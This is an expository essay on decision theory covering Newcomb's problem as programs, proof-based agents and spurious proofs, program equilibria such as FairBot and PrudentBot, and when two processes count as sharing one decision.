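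The formula doesn't include a method for estimating *p* and *q*, so the unspecified subroutine alone must identify which processes depend on the agent.

### Newcomb's problem as a short program

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, replaces the intuition subroutine with a search for proofs. This is the kind of approach that Soares and Fallenstein contrast with graphs. The world in Slepnev's version is a known program with no element of chance. In simplified form, with 1 for taking only box B and 2 for taking both boxes, Newcomb's problem becomes:

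```
def world():
    box_B = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    extra = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return box_B + extra
```

The predictor runs agent() to decide whether to fill box B, and the next line runs agent() again for the actual choice. The agent has the source code of both programs. It searches all proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U". When the search ends, it picks the theorem with the highest U and returns the corresponding A. Two short proofs are enough:

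- Suppose agent() returns 1. Then box_B is 1,000,000 and extra is 0, so world() returns 1,000,000.
- Suppose agent() returns 2. Then box_B is 0 and extra is 1,000, so world() returns 1,000.

The agent returns 1 and gets the million. Neither proof depends on how agent() works.

Like the fixed computations in Yudkowsky's theory, agent() and world() take no inputs, and each has only one possible result. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) argues that the agent can still control those results. By returning 1, the agent makes the statement "agent() returns 1" true, and "world() returns 1,000,000" follows from it.

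The theorem about two-boxing is stranger, because its "if" part is false. In standard logic, any conditional with a false "if" part is true, so it is also true that if agent() returns 2, world() returns a billion. Slepnev argues that the agent normally can't prove this. If it found proofs of two different payoffs for two-boxing, they would together imply that it doesn't two-box, and from that it could prove any payoff for two-boxing, including a billion dollars. It would then two-box to get the billion, contradicting what it had proved. So the agent can't find two such proofs if arithmetic is consistent and the search runs long enough to reach the billion-dollar theorem.

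### Recognising a predictor with different code

In the program above, the predictor is simply another call to agent(). Whoever wrote the program has already decided that the predictor makes the agent's decision. Nesov removes this assumption by using a different program, agent2(), for the prediction:

```
def world2():
    box_B = 1000000 if agent2() == 1 else 0
    extra = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
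    return box_B + extra
```

The two programs return the same number but may otherwise look nothing alike. An agent that searched the world program for its own code would find only the call that determines its act, and it would treat the contents of box B as fixed. An agent that searches for proofs can do better:

1. It proves that agent2() and agent() return the same number.
2. It supposes that agent() returns 1. Then agent2() also returns 1, so box B is full and world2() returns 1,000,000.
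3. It supposes that agent() returns 2. Then agent2() also returns 2, so box B is empty and world2() returns 1,000.
4. It returns 1.

Nesov concludes that the statement of a decision problem should not specify what depends on the agent's choice. He gives a third version, world3(action), which takes the agent's act as a parameter but still calls agent2() for the prediction. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would compare world3(1) with world3(2) without changing the call to agent2(), and two-boxing would come out $1,000 ahead whatever agent2() returns. If the agent instead puts its own program in place of the parameter, it gets world2() back and can work out for itself what depends on its choice. In reply to a reader, Nesov adds that the world program could use a different program for the act as well, in which case the agent's own code would not appear anywhere in it.

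Like Yudkowsky's earlier theory, this approach treats two processes as sharing a decision if their outputs provably match. This is less demanding than requiring the same input-output map, because programs without inputs each have only one output to compare. But the agent now has to find the proof itself, so whether it counts two processes as one decision depends on how well it can reason. Two agents might have the same relation to a predictor, but only the one with time to search for longer proofs would discover the match.

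Fallible predictors are a difficulty here too, but Dai's list of programs can handle some of them. Suppose the predictor runs a perfect copy of the agent, but a random fault reverses its forecast one time in a hundred. The agent can consider 100 equally likely world programs, 99 with a correct forecast and one with a reversed forecast. It can prove what each act yields in each program, and the average payoffs are the familiar $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. If the predictor errs because its model of the agent is crude, there may be no such list, and the agent must again rely on mathematical intuition.

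### Proofs that make themselves true

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that an agent of this kind can find a valid proof that leads it to a bad choice. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, works through a case with no predictor at all. The agent gets $5 if it takes action 1 and $10 if it does anything else. Let X be the statement "if the agent takes action 1 it gets $5, and if it doesn't, it gets at most $5". A separate program searches for a proof of X and passes any proof it finds to the agent. The agent checks the proof and, if it is valid, takes action 1. The trouble arises as follows:

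1. Suppose X has a proof. The search program will find it and pass it to the agent.
2. The agent will confirm that the proof is valid and take action 1.
3. It will get $5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is also true, because its "if" part is false.
4. So if X has a proof, X is true. The proof system can itself prove this.
5. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" can also prove X.

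X is therefore provable, and the agent takes $5 when it could have had $10. Such proofs are called spurious. They contain no logical error, but their claim about the rejected option is true only because the agent rejects it.

Preferring short proofs doesn't solve the problem. Slepnev adds a long calculation to the branch of the program that pays $10. This lengthens the straightforward proof that the other action is better, but it barely affects the spurious proof, which can ignore that branch. An agent that considers proofs from shortest to longest may then find the spurious one first.

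Spurious proofs can stop an agent from benefiting even when it correctly identifies a predictor's output with its own. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has proved that agent2() matches it, then finds a valid proof that it will take both boxes. It can now prove "if I take only box B, I get nothing", because the "if" part is false. It takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The agent was right that the two outputs match, but it had no reliable way to work out what would follow if both had been to take only box B.

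The rule of provable matching can also produce the opposite mistake, counting a coincidence as a copy. An agent that could prove its own output was 1 could also prove that it matched a program that always returns 1, and the rule would then require it to count that program as a copy of itself. The rule separates copies from coincidences only while the agent can't prove what it will do.

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, uses this observation to block spurious proofs. The agent in this model can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given statement has a proof. It follows three steps:

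1. If there is a proof that it will not take some action, it takes that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action it finds a payoff that provably follows from taking it.
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

The first step is called the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other. Suppose the system could prove that one-boxing yields $42. It can also prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so it could prove that the agent does not one-box. The agent would then one-box under the first step, and the system would have proved a falsehood. A system that proves only true statements therefore cannot prove the $42 payoff or any other wrong payoff. For the same reason, it cannot prove that the agent matches a program that always returns 1.

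No real computer has such an oracle. In the discussion of the post, one participant proposed giving the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no action would be impossible. Slepnev replied that the copies would have to use correlated random events. If they acted at random independently, then whenever the agent took one box by chance, the predictor's copy would probably have taken two and box B would be empty, so one-boxing would look worthless. To make the random events coincide, someone would first have to know which processes were copies of the agent, which is what the agent was supposed to work out.

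*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* also gives a counterexample to Scott Garrabrant's informal conjecture that proof length could distinguish genuine consequences from spurious ones. In the example, action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that doing so pays 10.

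Mathematicians generally believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 would presumably yield 10. But Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, and it does prove that this agent takes action 1 only if the axioms are inconsistent. It therefore also proves that "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0", and the agent chooses the action that yields 5. The proof is short and valid, but intuitively the agent would not have received 0 if it had taken action 1.

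### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied a related question and reached more definite results. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses the player's action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004.

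Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot and notes that J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee had described the same idea in the 1980s. With the payoffs from the twin case, two CliqueBots earn $1,000,000 each. If one player submits any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most $1,000, so the pair of CliqueBots is an equilibrium.

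Tennenholtz also proved that players can achieve a set of payoffs in a program equilibrium if and only if independent strategies could produce those payoffs and each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold them to. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates this general theorem.

A causal decision theorist can accept these results, because the opponent's program reads the player's program, so the player's choice of program causally influences what the opponent does. Program equilibrium therefore doesn't support one-boxing. It is useful here because it lets us directly compare different ways for one program to recognise another.

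CliqueBot's test fails even after a change that has no effect on how the program works. Suppose one player's copy contains an extra comment, a line of text that the computer ignores when it runs the program. Each program compares the other's code with its own, finds a difference, and defects. Both players' earnings fall from $1,000,000 to $1,000.

### Cooperation that survives a change of code

Barasz and colleagues use programs that search for proofs about each other instead of comparing code. Their program FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When FairBot plays against itself, each copy's choice depends on whether it can prove that the other will cooperate, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem possible.

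Suppose again that one copy has an extra comment. Let A be the statement "the original cooperates with the edited copy", and B the statement "the edited copy cooperates with the original".

1. If A has a proof, the edited copy will find it and cooperate, so B is true.
2. If B has a proof, the original will find it and cooperate, so A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each. So if "A and B" has a proof, A and B are both true.
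4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

In this case, each player gets $1,000,000 because of the same theorem that led Slepnev's agent to take $5. The argument doesn't depend on the comment or the programming language. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different formal systems, as long as the systems have enough in common. They credit the original proof to Slepnev, who asked in *AI cooperation in practice* (2010) whether a program written by humans could cooperate with a completely different one written by aliens.

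They also prove a more general result about modal agents, which are programs, like FairBot, whose actions depend only on what is provable about the opponent's behaviour. Every modal agent treats behaviourally equivalent opponents alike. Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if Peano arithmetic proves that they act alike against every opponent. CliqueBot does not treat such programs alike, because it cooperates with exact copies of itself but defects against an equivalent program written differently.

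FairBot's search has no time limit, but the result doesn't depend on that. Andrew Critch and colleagues (2022) studied DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which considers only proofs up to a fixed length and also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) verified results of this kind with the computer proof checker Lean 4. They also settled how DupocBot fares against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection.

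All these programs need to see the opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that receives only a belief about its opponent. If it receives the same belief whatever the opponent submits, its action can't depend on the opponent's program. The players are then back in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Twins in separate rooms are in this position unless they have some other reason to think they will decide alike.

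### Running the opponent

Proofs about a large and opaque program, such as a neural network, may be impossible to find. Another approach is to run the opponent's program and see what it does. But if two programs simulate each other, each simulation starts another and the process never ends. Cooper and colleagues describe a solution that Oesterheld published in 2019, a program called εGroundedFairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move.

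If two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one program cooperates without running a simulation. The program simulating it copies that result, as does each program further up the chain, so both players cooperate. If ε is 0.1, the chain contains nine simulations on average. An opponent that always defects benefits when the program cooperates unconditionally, but it earns an average of 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, less than the $1,000,000 it would earn by cooperating.

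An extra comment makes no difference to this program, since it responds only to what the opponent does.

| Program | What it checks | Two identical copies | One copy has an extra comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | The opponent's code | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| FairBot | What it can prove about the opponent | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| εGroundedFairBot | What the opponent does in a simulation | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

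Simulation works less well with three players. Each program then has two opponents to simulate, so each simulation starts 2 × (1 − ε) more on average. If ε is less than a half, the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving the programs a shared source of random numbers, which lets them coordinate when to stop. They prove that without shared randomness, programs based on simulation cannot reach every equilibrium covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

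In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), large language models write the competing programs after seeing earlier ones, without using formal proof or simulation. The best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such code, so a reader can often judge what a program will do without proving it.

### Partners that are not copies

FairBot cooperates with any program it can prove will cooperate with it, even when defecting would earn more. CooperateBot, for example, always cooperates, so FairBot gives up $1,000 by cooperating with it instead of defecting. Barasz and colleagues compare this to repaying a cold virus for not making its host sicker.

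Their program PrudentBot avoids the mistake with an additional test. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. It uses a slightly stronger set of axioms for the second proof. CooperateBot fails this test because it cooperates even with DefectBot. FairBot and another PrudentBot both pass.

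The additional test checks whether the opponent's behaviour varies with the program it faces. Barasz and colleagues prove that modal agents need a test of this general kind, because a modal agent that considers only how the opponent treats it cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Any rule that identifies copies only by whether two outputs match has the same weakness, since a program that always cooperates will match any agent that happens to cooperate.

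PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other although they follow different rules, so provable cooperation doesn't require two programs to compute the same function. Computing the same function also doesn't guarantee that opponents will treat two programs the same way. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the opponent would cooperate with FairBot. FairBot cooperates under the same condition, so the two act alike against every opponent.

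Now suppose they each meet a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code. FairBot proves that this program will cooperate with it, and both earn $1,000,000. JustBot also proves that the program will cooperate with FairBot, and therefore cooperates, but the program defects because JustBot's code is different, leaving JustBot with nothing. FairBot and JustBot compute the same function, but they can still get different outcomes against an opponent that reads their code.

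## Contexts: when two nodes can replace each other in a decision

The case of FairBot and JustBot suggests that whether two processes count as one decision depends partly on their context, which includes the input each process receives and the part of the world or program that uses its output. A difference in either can make two runs of the same code count as separate decisions.

### The input belongs to the node

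In functional decision theory (FDT), a new observation changes the node on which an agent intervenes. Two copies of an agent that run the same code but see different things therefore have separate nodes, just as 678 × 987 and 678 × 988 are different products even though one calculator can work out both.

In 2010 Dai noticed that separate nodes cause trouble for his updateless decision theory (UDT). He imagined an agent that learns there are now two copies of it, numbered 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing otherwise.

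Let S be the program that both copies run, so that S(1) is its output on input 1. In the original version of UDT, a copy that receives input 1 looks for the best output for that input alone. To do so it must work out what S(1) = A would imply about S(2). Neither possible answer helps:

- Suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. The copies match whatever they do, and they get nothing.
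- Suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Both options now look worth $10, so copy 1 might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, and they get nothing.

Dai's remedy was to have each copy choose a whole policy before it takes its own number into account. There are only four policies to compare:

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy gets |
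|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

A copy that follows the revised theory, UDT1.1, picks one of the two policies tied for best and then looks up the output for its own number. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way. If they pick the policy that comes first in the table, copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and each gets $10.

In the original theory, S(1) and S(2) are separate decisions, and each copy has to guess how they are related. In UDT1.1, the revised theory, the copies make a single decision by choosing a policy, and then carry out different parts of that policy. Two processes can therefore make one decision even if they receive different inputs and act differently.

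Giving the copies better beliefs would not rescue the original theory. If copy 1 is sure that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 is sure that copy 1 will choose A, then copy 1 does best by choosing A and copy 2 by choosing B. But whoever supplies those beliefs has already picked the winning policy, and the theory still provides no way to find it.

### Actions or policies

The original theory fails in Dai's case even without the tie. In the discussion of *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a participant changes the payoffs so that both copies prefer one of the two winning outcomes. This leaves only one best policy, but an agent that searches for proofs still cannot find it by considering only its own input. The agent looks for theorems of the form "if every copy that receives this input takes this action, the payoff is X", and these are hard to prove because the payoff also depends on a copy that receives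 the other input.

The same participant describes a game in which Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms with two numbered buttons each. An experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the instructions may differ. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither obeys, they win nothing. An agent told to press button 1 can't prove that obeying yields $500, since the other player may have a different instruction, but an agent that considers policies can immediately prove that the policy "press whichever button the experimenter names" yields $500.

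This second game is a problem only for agents that rely on proofs. An agent that works with probabilities can reason that obeying is better whatever the other player does, because it raises the prize from $100 to $500 if the other player obeys and from nothing to $100 if not. It would need a policy only if it thought that obeying made the other player less likely to obey. Dai's case is harder because the better option depends on what the other copy does.

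FDT's equation compares actions for the observation the agent has actually received, like the original version of UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares policies, and that the change matters in "certain multi-agent dilemmas" but not in their paper. A critic in *Let’s Discuss Functional Decision Theory* objected that it matters more widely. Soares replied that he knew of no case that needed the change and didn't involve some sort of coordination between agents. The discussion includes three versions of a single problem that test this claim:

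- Two people wake up, one in a red room and one in a blue room, and each presses button A or button B. If they press different buttons, each gets $100.
- One person wakes up with amnesia on two consecutive days, in a red room on one day and a blue room on the other. She gets $100 if she presses different buttons on the two days.
- One person wakes up in a red or blue room, and a predictor works out what she would have pressed in a room of the other colour. She gets $100 if the two buttons differ.

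The policy "A in the red room, B in the blue room" wins every time, although only one version has two people. Soares's claim holds if the predictor's model of the person counts as a second agent. But Newcomb's problem would then be a multi-agent dilemma too, and the label would not help much in deciding which problems need policies.

Another participant gives an example in which an agent learns a digit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then takes action 0 or 1. A predictor who doesn't know the digit estimates *p*₀, the probability that she takes action 1 after seeing 0, and *p*₁, the probability that she takes action 1 after seeing 1. Her payoff is *p*₀ − 100 × (*p*₀ − *p*₁)².

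Suppose she would take action 0 in both cases, which gives her a payoff of 0. If she imagines changing only what she does after seeing 0, the payoff is 1 − 100 = −99. If she imagines changing only what she does after seeing 1, it is −100. So if she considers each node separately, she will keep taking action 0 at both. Yet the policy of taking action 1 in both cases would give her a payoff of 1, the highest possible.

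But success in a coordination game is weak evidence that the players make one decision. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* argues that if all the players want the same outcome, the best joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by departing from it alone. A player can follow such a policy without assuming that the others run her code, provided they are sensible and have nothing to gain by cheating her. The author expresses doubts about the argument, and it does not extend to the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting. The case for cooperation there depends on some further connection between the players.

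Whether an observation creates a separate decision also matters in a case called Bomb, where the agent can see that one of her options will kill her.

### When no context can tell two programs apart

Programmers often want to know whether they can replace one piece of code with another, perhaps a faster one, without causing errors elsewhere in the program. *An Introduction to Logical Relations* (2019) defines a program context as a complete program with exactly one hole. Two pieces of code are observationally equivalent if, in every context, the program gives the same result with either of them in the hole.

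*Bialgebraic Reasoning on Higher-Order Program Equivalence* (2024) gives a formal definition, where C[p] stands for the context C with the program p in its hole:

```
p ≃ q   if and only if, for every context C,
        C[p] halts exactly when C[q] halts
```

Checking only whether programs halt can still distinguish two programs that halt with different answers, because any difference a context can detect can be turned into a difference in halting. For example, if one program returns 7 and another returns 8, a programmer can write a context that halts on receiving 7 and otherwise runs forever. One such context is enough to show that two programs are not equivalent, but showing that they are equivalent is much harder because the proof must cover every context.

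Whether two programs can replace each other depends on what information the context has about them. A context that receives only the answer can't distinguish a program that uses Gauss's shortcut from one that adds the numbers in order. A context that also measures running time might distinguish them, and one that has access to their code can. So two programs that compute the same function are interchangeable in every context only if nothing around them depends on how they compute it.

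Whether two programs are equivalent can also depend on how often a context uses them. In *Program Equivalence in Linear Contexts*, Deng and Zhang (2011) consider contexts that run a program exactly once. They point out that standard methods fail to identify programs that are equivalent in such contexts, particularly when a program can behave in more than one way on the same input.

Suppose the copies in Dai's game decide by coin toss, and either each copy tosses its own coin or both read the result of a single toss. These two designs are interchangeable in a context that uses only one copy, because that copy chooses A half the time either way. But Dai's payoffs depend on both copies. With separate coins, they choose different options half the time, so each copy's expected payoff is $5, whereas with a shared coin they always match and get nothing.

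### The same act in every environment

Another version of the replacement test applies to an agent's options. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, represent a decision with a set of acts A, a set of environments E, and a rule that gives the world that results from each pair. They write *a* · *e* for the world that results from act *a* in environment *e*. Two acts are equivalent when they lead to the same world in every environment:

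```
a₀ ~ a₁   if and only if   a₀ · e = a₁ · e   for every e in E
```

In a table with a row for each act and a column for each environment, equivalent acts have identical rows. Garrabrant and colleagues delete the duplicate rows because two acts with the same outcomes are the same act "as far as the agent is concerned". They also delete duplicate columns.

Agreement in a single environment isn't enough. In one of their examples, a driver is choosing between a seaside road and a highway, and the numbers represent how much she likes each outcome:

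| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

On a cloudy day the two roads are equally good. Someone with data only from cloudy days might conclude that the driver's choice of road never matters. Similarly, two predictors that give the same forecast today might have given different ones if the agent had decided differently.

Whether two rows match also depends on how much detail the table includes. In *Biextensional Equivalence*, part of Garrabrant's original presentation of the framework, an agent chooses whether to think about green or red and whether to walk or stay at home. The environment is either safe or full of bears. If the table includes the agent's thoughts, she has four distinct options. If it leaves them out, walking while thinking about green has the same row as walking while thinking about red, and she has only two.

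Garrabrant does not regard any one way of dividing the world into agent and environment as the true one, but some descriptions are safer than others for a given decision. Bears don't react to the colour a walker is thinking about, so a description of the walker's options can safely omit it. A mind-reading predictor might react to the colour, and then omitting it would merge options that lead to different payoffs.

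Cartesian frames can't settle which processes share a decision, because they compare one agent's options and allow every act to occur in every environment. Garrabrant and colleagues' table for Newcomb's problem has a row for each choice and a column for each state of the opaque box, so one entry represents taking both boxes when the opaque box is full. The table doesn't show that a reliable predictor makes this outcome unlikely. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities for future work.

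### Interchangeable nodes

An agent deciding how many boxes to take can ignore most of the differences that a programmer might care about. It makes no difference to her how long the predictor takes or how well it would forecast a game of chess. What matters is how much each option is worth. Two nodes are interchangeable for a decision if each could replace the other in every relevant context without changing the expected utility of any option:

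```
EU(a, C[m]) = EU(a, C[n])   for every option a
                            and every relevant context C
```

Here *m* and *n* are the nodes, and C[m] is the decision problem with *m* in place. For an FDT agent, *m* may take a different value under each option, so the test covers the values a node would take under all of her options, including those she will reject.

None of the works above states this condition. It combines the programmers' replacement test with the emphasis on outcomes in *Cartesian Frames* and the hypothetical reasoning in FDT, so it lacks the theorems that support observational equivalence.

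Two nodes can be interchangeable in a decision even if they sometimes disagree. Suppose two predictors each make a mistake 1% of the time, but never about the same person, so they disagree about 2% of people. If an agent has no idea whether she is one of those people, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000 whichever predictor she faces.

In another respect the condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose a sponsor gives the agent an extra $5,000 if the predictor runs her exact code. Replacing that predictor with an equivalent program would cost her $5,000 whichever option she chose. The two programs therefore fail the condition, although her best option is the same with either. If she only cares about choosing correctly, it is enough that the differences in expected utility between her options stay the same.

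### Four predictors with the same forecast

Suppose an agent is going to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and consider four predictors that could each have forecast this correctly:

- The first runs her own code on the input that she will receive.
- The second runs a rewritten program that returns the same output as hers on every input.
- The third is a plaque with the words "one-box" on it, which serves as the forecast for every player.
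- The fourth is a test for a gene that matches people's choices 99% of the time, and the agent's result is "one-box".

In each case box B contains $1,000,000. The table gives her payoffs for both options as an FDT agent would calculate them.

| Predictor | Runs her code? | Actual forecast | Match with players' choices | Forecast if she two-boxes | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
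| Her own code | Yes | One-box | Always | Two-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Rewritten program | No | One-box | Always | Two-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Plaque | No | One-box | Only if they one-box | One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Gene test | No | One-box | 99% of the time | One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

All four forecasts are the same, but she should take one box with either program and both boxes with the plaque or the gene test. She can't work out which predictors share her decision from the actual forecast alone. She also needs to know what each would have forecast if she had decided differently.

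Her own code and the rewritten program are interchangeable here because they give the same forecast under both options, while the plaque matches them only if she takes one box. A rule that required identical code would exclude the rewritten program and cost her $999,000, and one that counted any process with the same output would include the plaque and make her give up $1,000 for nothing.

A participant in the discussion of *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* similarly argues that a forecaster who examines a program unrelated to the player's own "is no predictor at all", so the player should take both boxes. The participant adds that there might be a tiny effect if the forecaster picks the program at random from a set that includes the player's.

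Suppose there are *N* programs, and only the player's own depends on her decision. Taking one box then raises the probability of a full box by 1/*N*, which adds $1,000,000/*N* to her expected payoff, or $1 if there are a million programs. Taking both boxes adds $1,000, so one-boxing is better only if there are fewer than 1,000 programs.

Unlike the plaque, the gene test is correlated with people's choices. An evidential decision theory (EDT) agent who hasn't seen her result may treat that correlation as a reason to one-box, but an FDT agent treats the gene like the smoking lesion and takes both boxes.

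If the FDT agent doesn't know her result, the plaque and the gene test are not strictly interchangeable. Box B is certainly full with the plaque, but it might be empty with the gene test, which lowers the value of both options. Her best choice is still the same, which is another reason to think the strict condition is stronger than a choice requires.

### Two runs of one program

Two runs of the agent's own code can affect different parts of her payoff. In the program for Newcomb's problem, one run determines whether box B is full, while the other determines whether she takes the extra $1,000. Considering every combination of outputs separately gives four payoffs:

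| Output of the forecasting run | Output of the run that controls her act | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | $1,000,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | $1,001,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | $0 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $1,000 |

Switching the forecasting run from one-boxing to two-boxing costs $1,000,000, while switching the other run in the same way gains $1,000. The runs therefore affect the payoff by very different amounts, even though they have the same code, input and output. Nodes are interchangeable because they return the same answer under every option, but that answer can matter more in one place than in the other.

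If both runs receive the same input, their choices must match, and the agent should take one box. If the predictor instead adds the label "simulation" to the forecasting run's input, the runs have separate nodes, and all four combinations of choices become available as policies. The best policy is then to one-box when the label is present and two-box when it is absent, which earns $1,001,000. To forecast reliably, the predictor must therefore give the forecasting run an input that the agent cannot distinguish from her own.

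### Who chooses the contexts

The definition of interchangeable nodes refers to every relevant context, so using it requires deciding which contexts are relevant. Computer scientists face a similar choice. Aubert and Varacca (2020), in *Processes, Systems and Tests*, point out that different people use contexts for different purposes. Programmers use them to build larger programs, users to supply input and receive output, testers to compare programs, and attackers to make programs fail.

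Aubert and Varacca survey several formal languages for describing programs that run at the same time. They find that researchers often restrict the set of contexts to make a theorem work or to avoid a technical difficulty, without explaining why the excluded contexts don't matter. They also ask why a tester or attacker should always have fewer tools than the programmer. A decision theorist could likewise get the desired verdict by leaving out the contexts that would contradict it.

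If the set of allowed contexts is too small, it merges nodes that should stay separate. In the extreme case, if the only contexts allowed were ones that discard whatever is in their hole, every program would be equivalent to every other. A less obvious mistake would be to test the four predictors only on the supposition that the agent takes one box. The plaque would then seem as good a copy of her as her own code.

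If the set of contexts is too large, it separates nodes that ought to count as one. *On Equivalences, Metrics, and Polynomial Time (Long Version)* (2015) includes a formal example. Its main definition excludes contexts that place the hole inside a recursion, which is a way of running code repeatedly. Allowing those contexts gives a "finer relation", one that distinguishes more programs. If contexts can read source code, an extra comment is enough to separate two copies. If they can also detect which machine a program is running on, no two copies are equivalent, and the agent would treat even a perfect simulation of herself as someone else's decision.

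The natural compromise is to include only the features of the world that can affect the payoff, but an agent may not know all of them. Garrabrant and colleagues connect their framework with what the statistician Leonard Savage called the problem of small worlds. People make decisions using simplified descriptions that leave out most of the world, and the best act in a simplified description is not guaranteed to be the best in a more detailed one.

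In one example of simplification, a shop has either apples or oranges and may also have chocolate, which an agent can ask for or not. If she likes both fruits equally, a description that records only her enjoyment can treat a shop with only apples and a shop with only oranges as the same environment. If she later learned that she was allergic to apples, she would have to distinguish the two shops again. Similarly, the agent's code and the rewritten program are interchangeable in a single round of Newcomb's problem, but not if the winner then plays a prisoner's dilemma against CliqueBot, which checks for identical code.

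An agent also can't identify the relevant contexts without already knowing something about what depends on her decision. This information is included in the descriptions of the plaque and rewritten program cases, but not when a person predicts her after a short conversation. To apply the test there, she would have to know what that person would have forecast if her decision function had returned a different answer, and she can't find that out from the definition of interchangeable nodes.

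## Practical tests for a shared decision process

An agent might still gather evidence about what her predictor would have forecast if she had decided differently. Three proposals for applying functional decision theory (FDT) take this approach, each using a test instead of a definition of "same algorithm". The agent can ask whether a forecast would change if her source code changed, infer the direction of dependence from probabilities, or search the world for processes that match her own reasoning.

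### Choosing the agent's source code

A defender of FDT suggests that in decision theory we ask what source code we would want an agent to be running when it reaches the boxes, rather than what it should choose there. The code is then an ordinary common cause of the agent's act and the forecast, like the policy in a mechanised causal graph.

We can test how much a forecast subjunctively depends on an agent by asking how much it relies on a correlation that nobody could break by choosing different code for the agent.

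Suppose 99% of brown-eyed people take one box in Newcomb's problem, 99% of blue-eyed people take both, and a predictor that looks only at eye colour is right 99% of the time. A programmer who builds a brown-eyed robot can make it take both boxes, and the predictor will still fill box B, so the robot gets $1,001,000. A blue-eyed robot will find box B empty whatever its code, so it gets $1,000 if it takes both boxes and nothing if it takes only box B. This predictor fails the test because the programmer can break the correlation between its prediction and the robot's choice, so both robots should take both boxes. A predictor that runs the robot's code passes, because changing the code to make a different choice would also change the prediction.

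An experimenter could carry out this test, which would be impossible if it required varying the value of 678 × 987. The experimenter could toss a coin for each of a hundred robots to decide whether to install a one-boxing or a two-boxing program, then count each predictor's correct forecasts. The eye-colour predictor would be right about half the time, and the predictor that runs the code would be right nearly every time.

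However, choosing code is a wider choice than FDT allows, because an FDT agent chooses only the output of a fixed decision function. For example, a judge might reward only programs that pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and punish any program that reaches the same option by other reasoning. A programmer facing this judge should install the alphabetical program. An FDT agent can pick the same option, but the judge will punish it for using different reasoning.

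People don't choose their own source code, and if they did, their existing code would make the choice. One reply to this regress is that an agent determines only how its code turns out to behave. But then the agent is choosing outputs again, and it has no programmer to ask which correlations would no longer hold.

### A predictor that studies past games

The source-code test's author thought it covered a case the original definition misses. A predictor might watch an agent play several rounds of Newcomb's problem and guess its next choice. Soares and Levinstein describe subjunctive dependence in terms of multiple implementations of the same function, but this predictor doesn't compute the agent's decision function. Its forecasts still depend on the agent's code, so it passes the source-code test.

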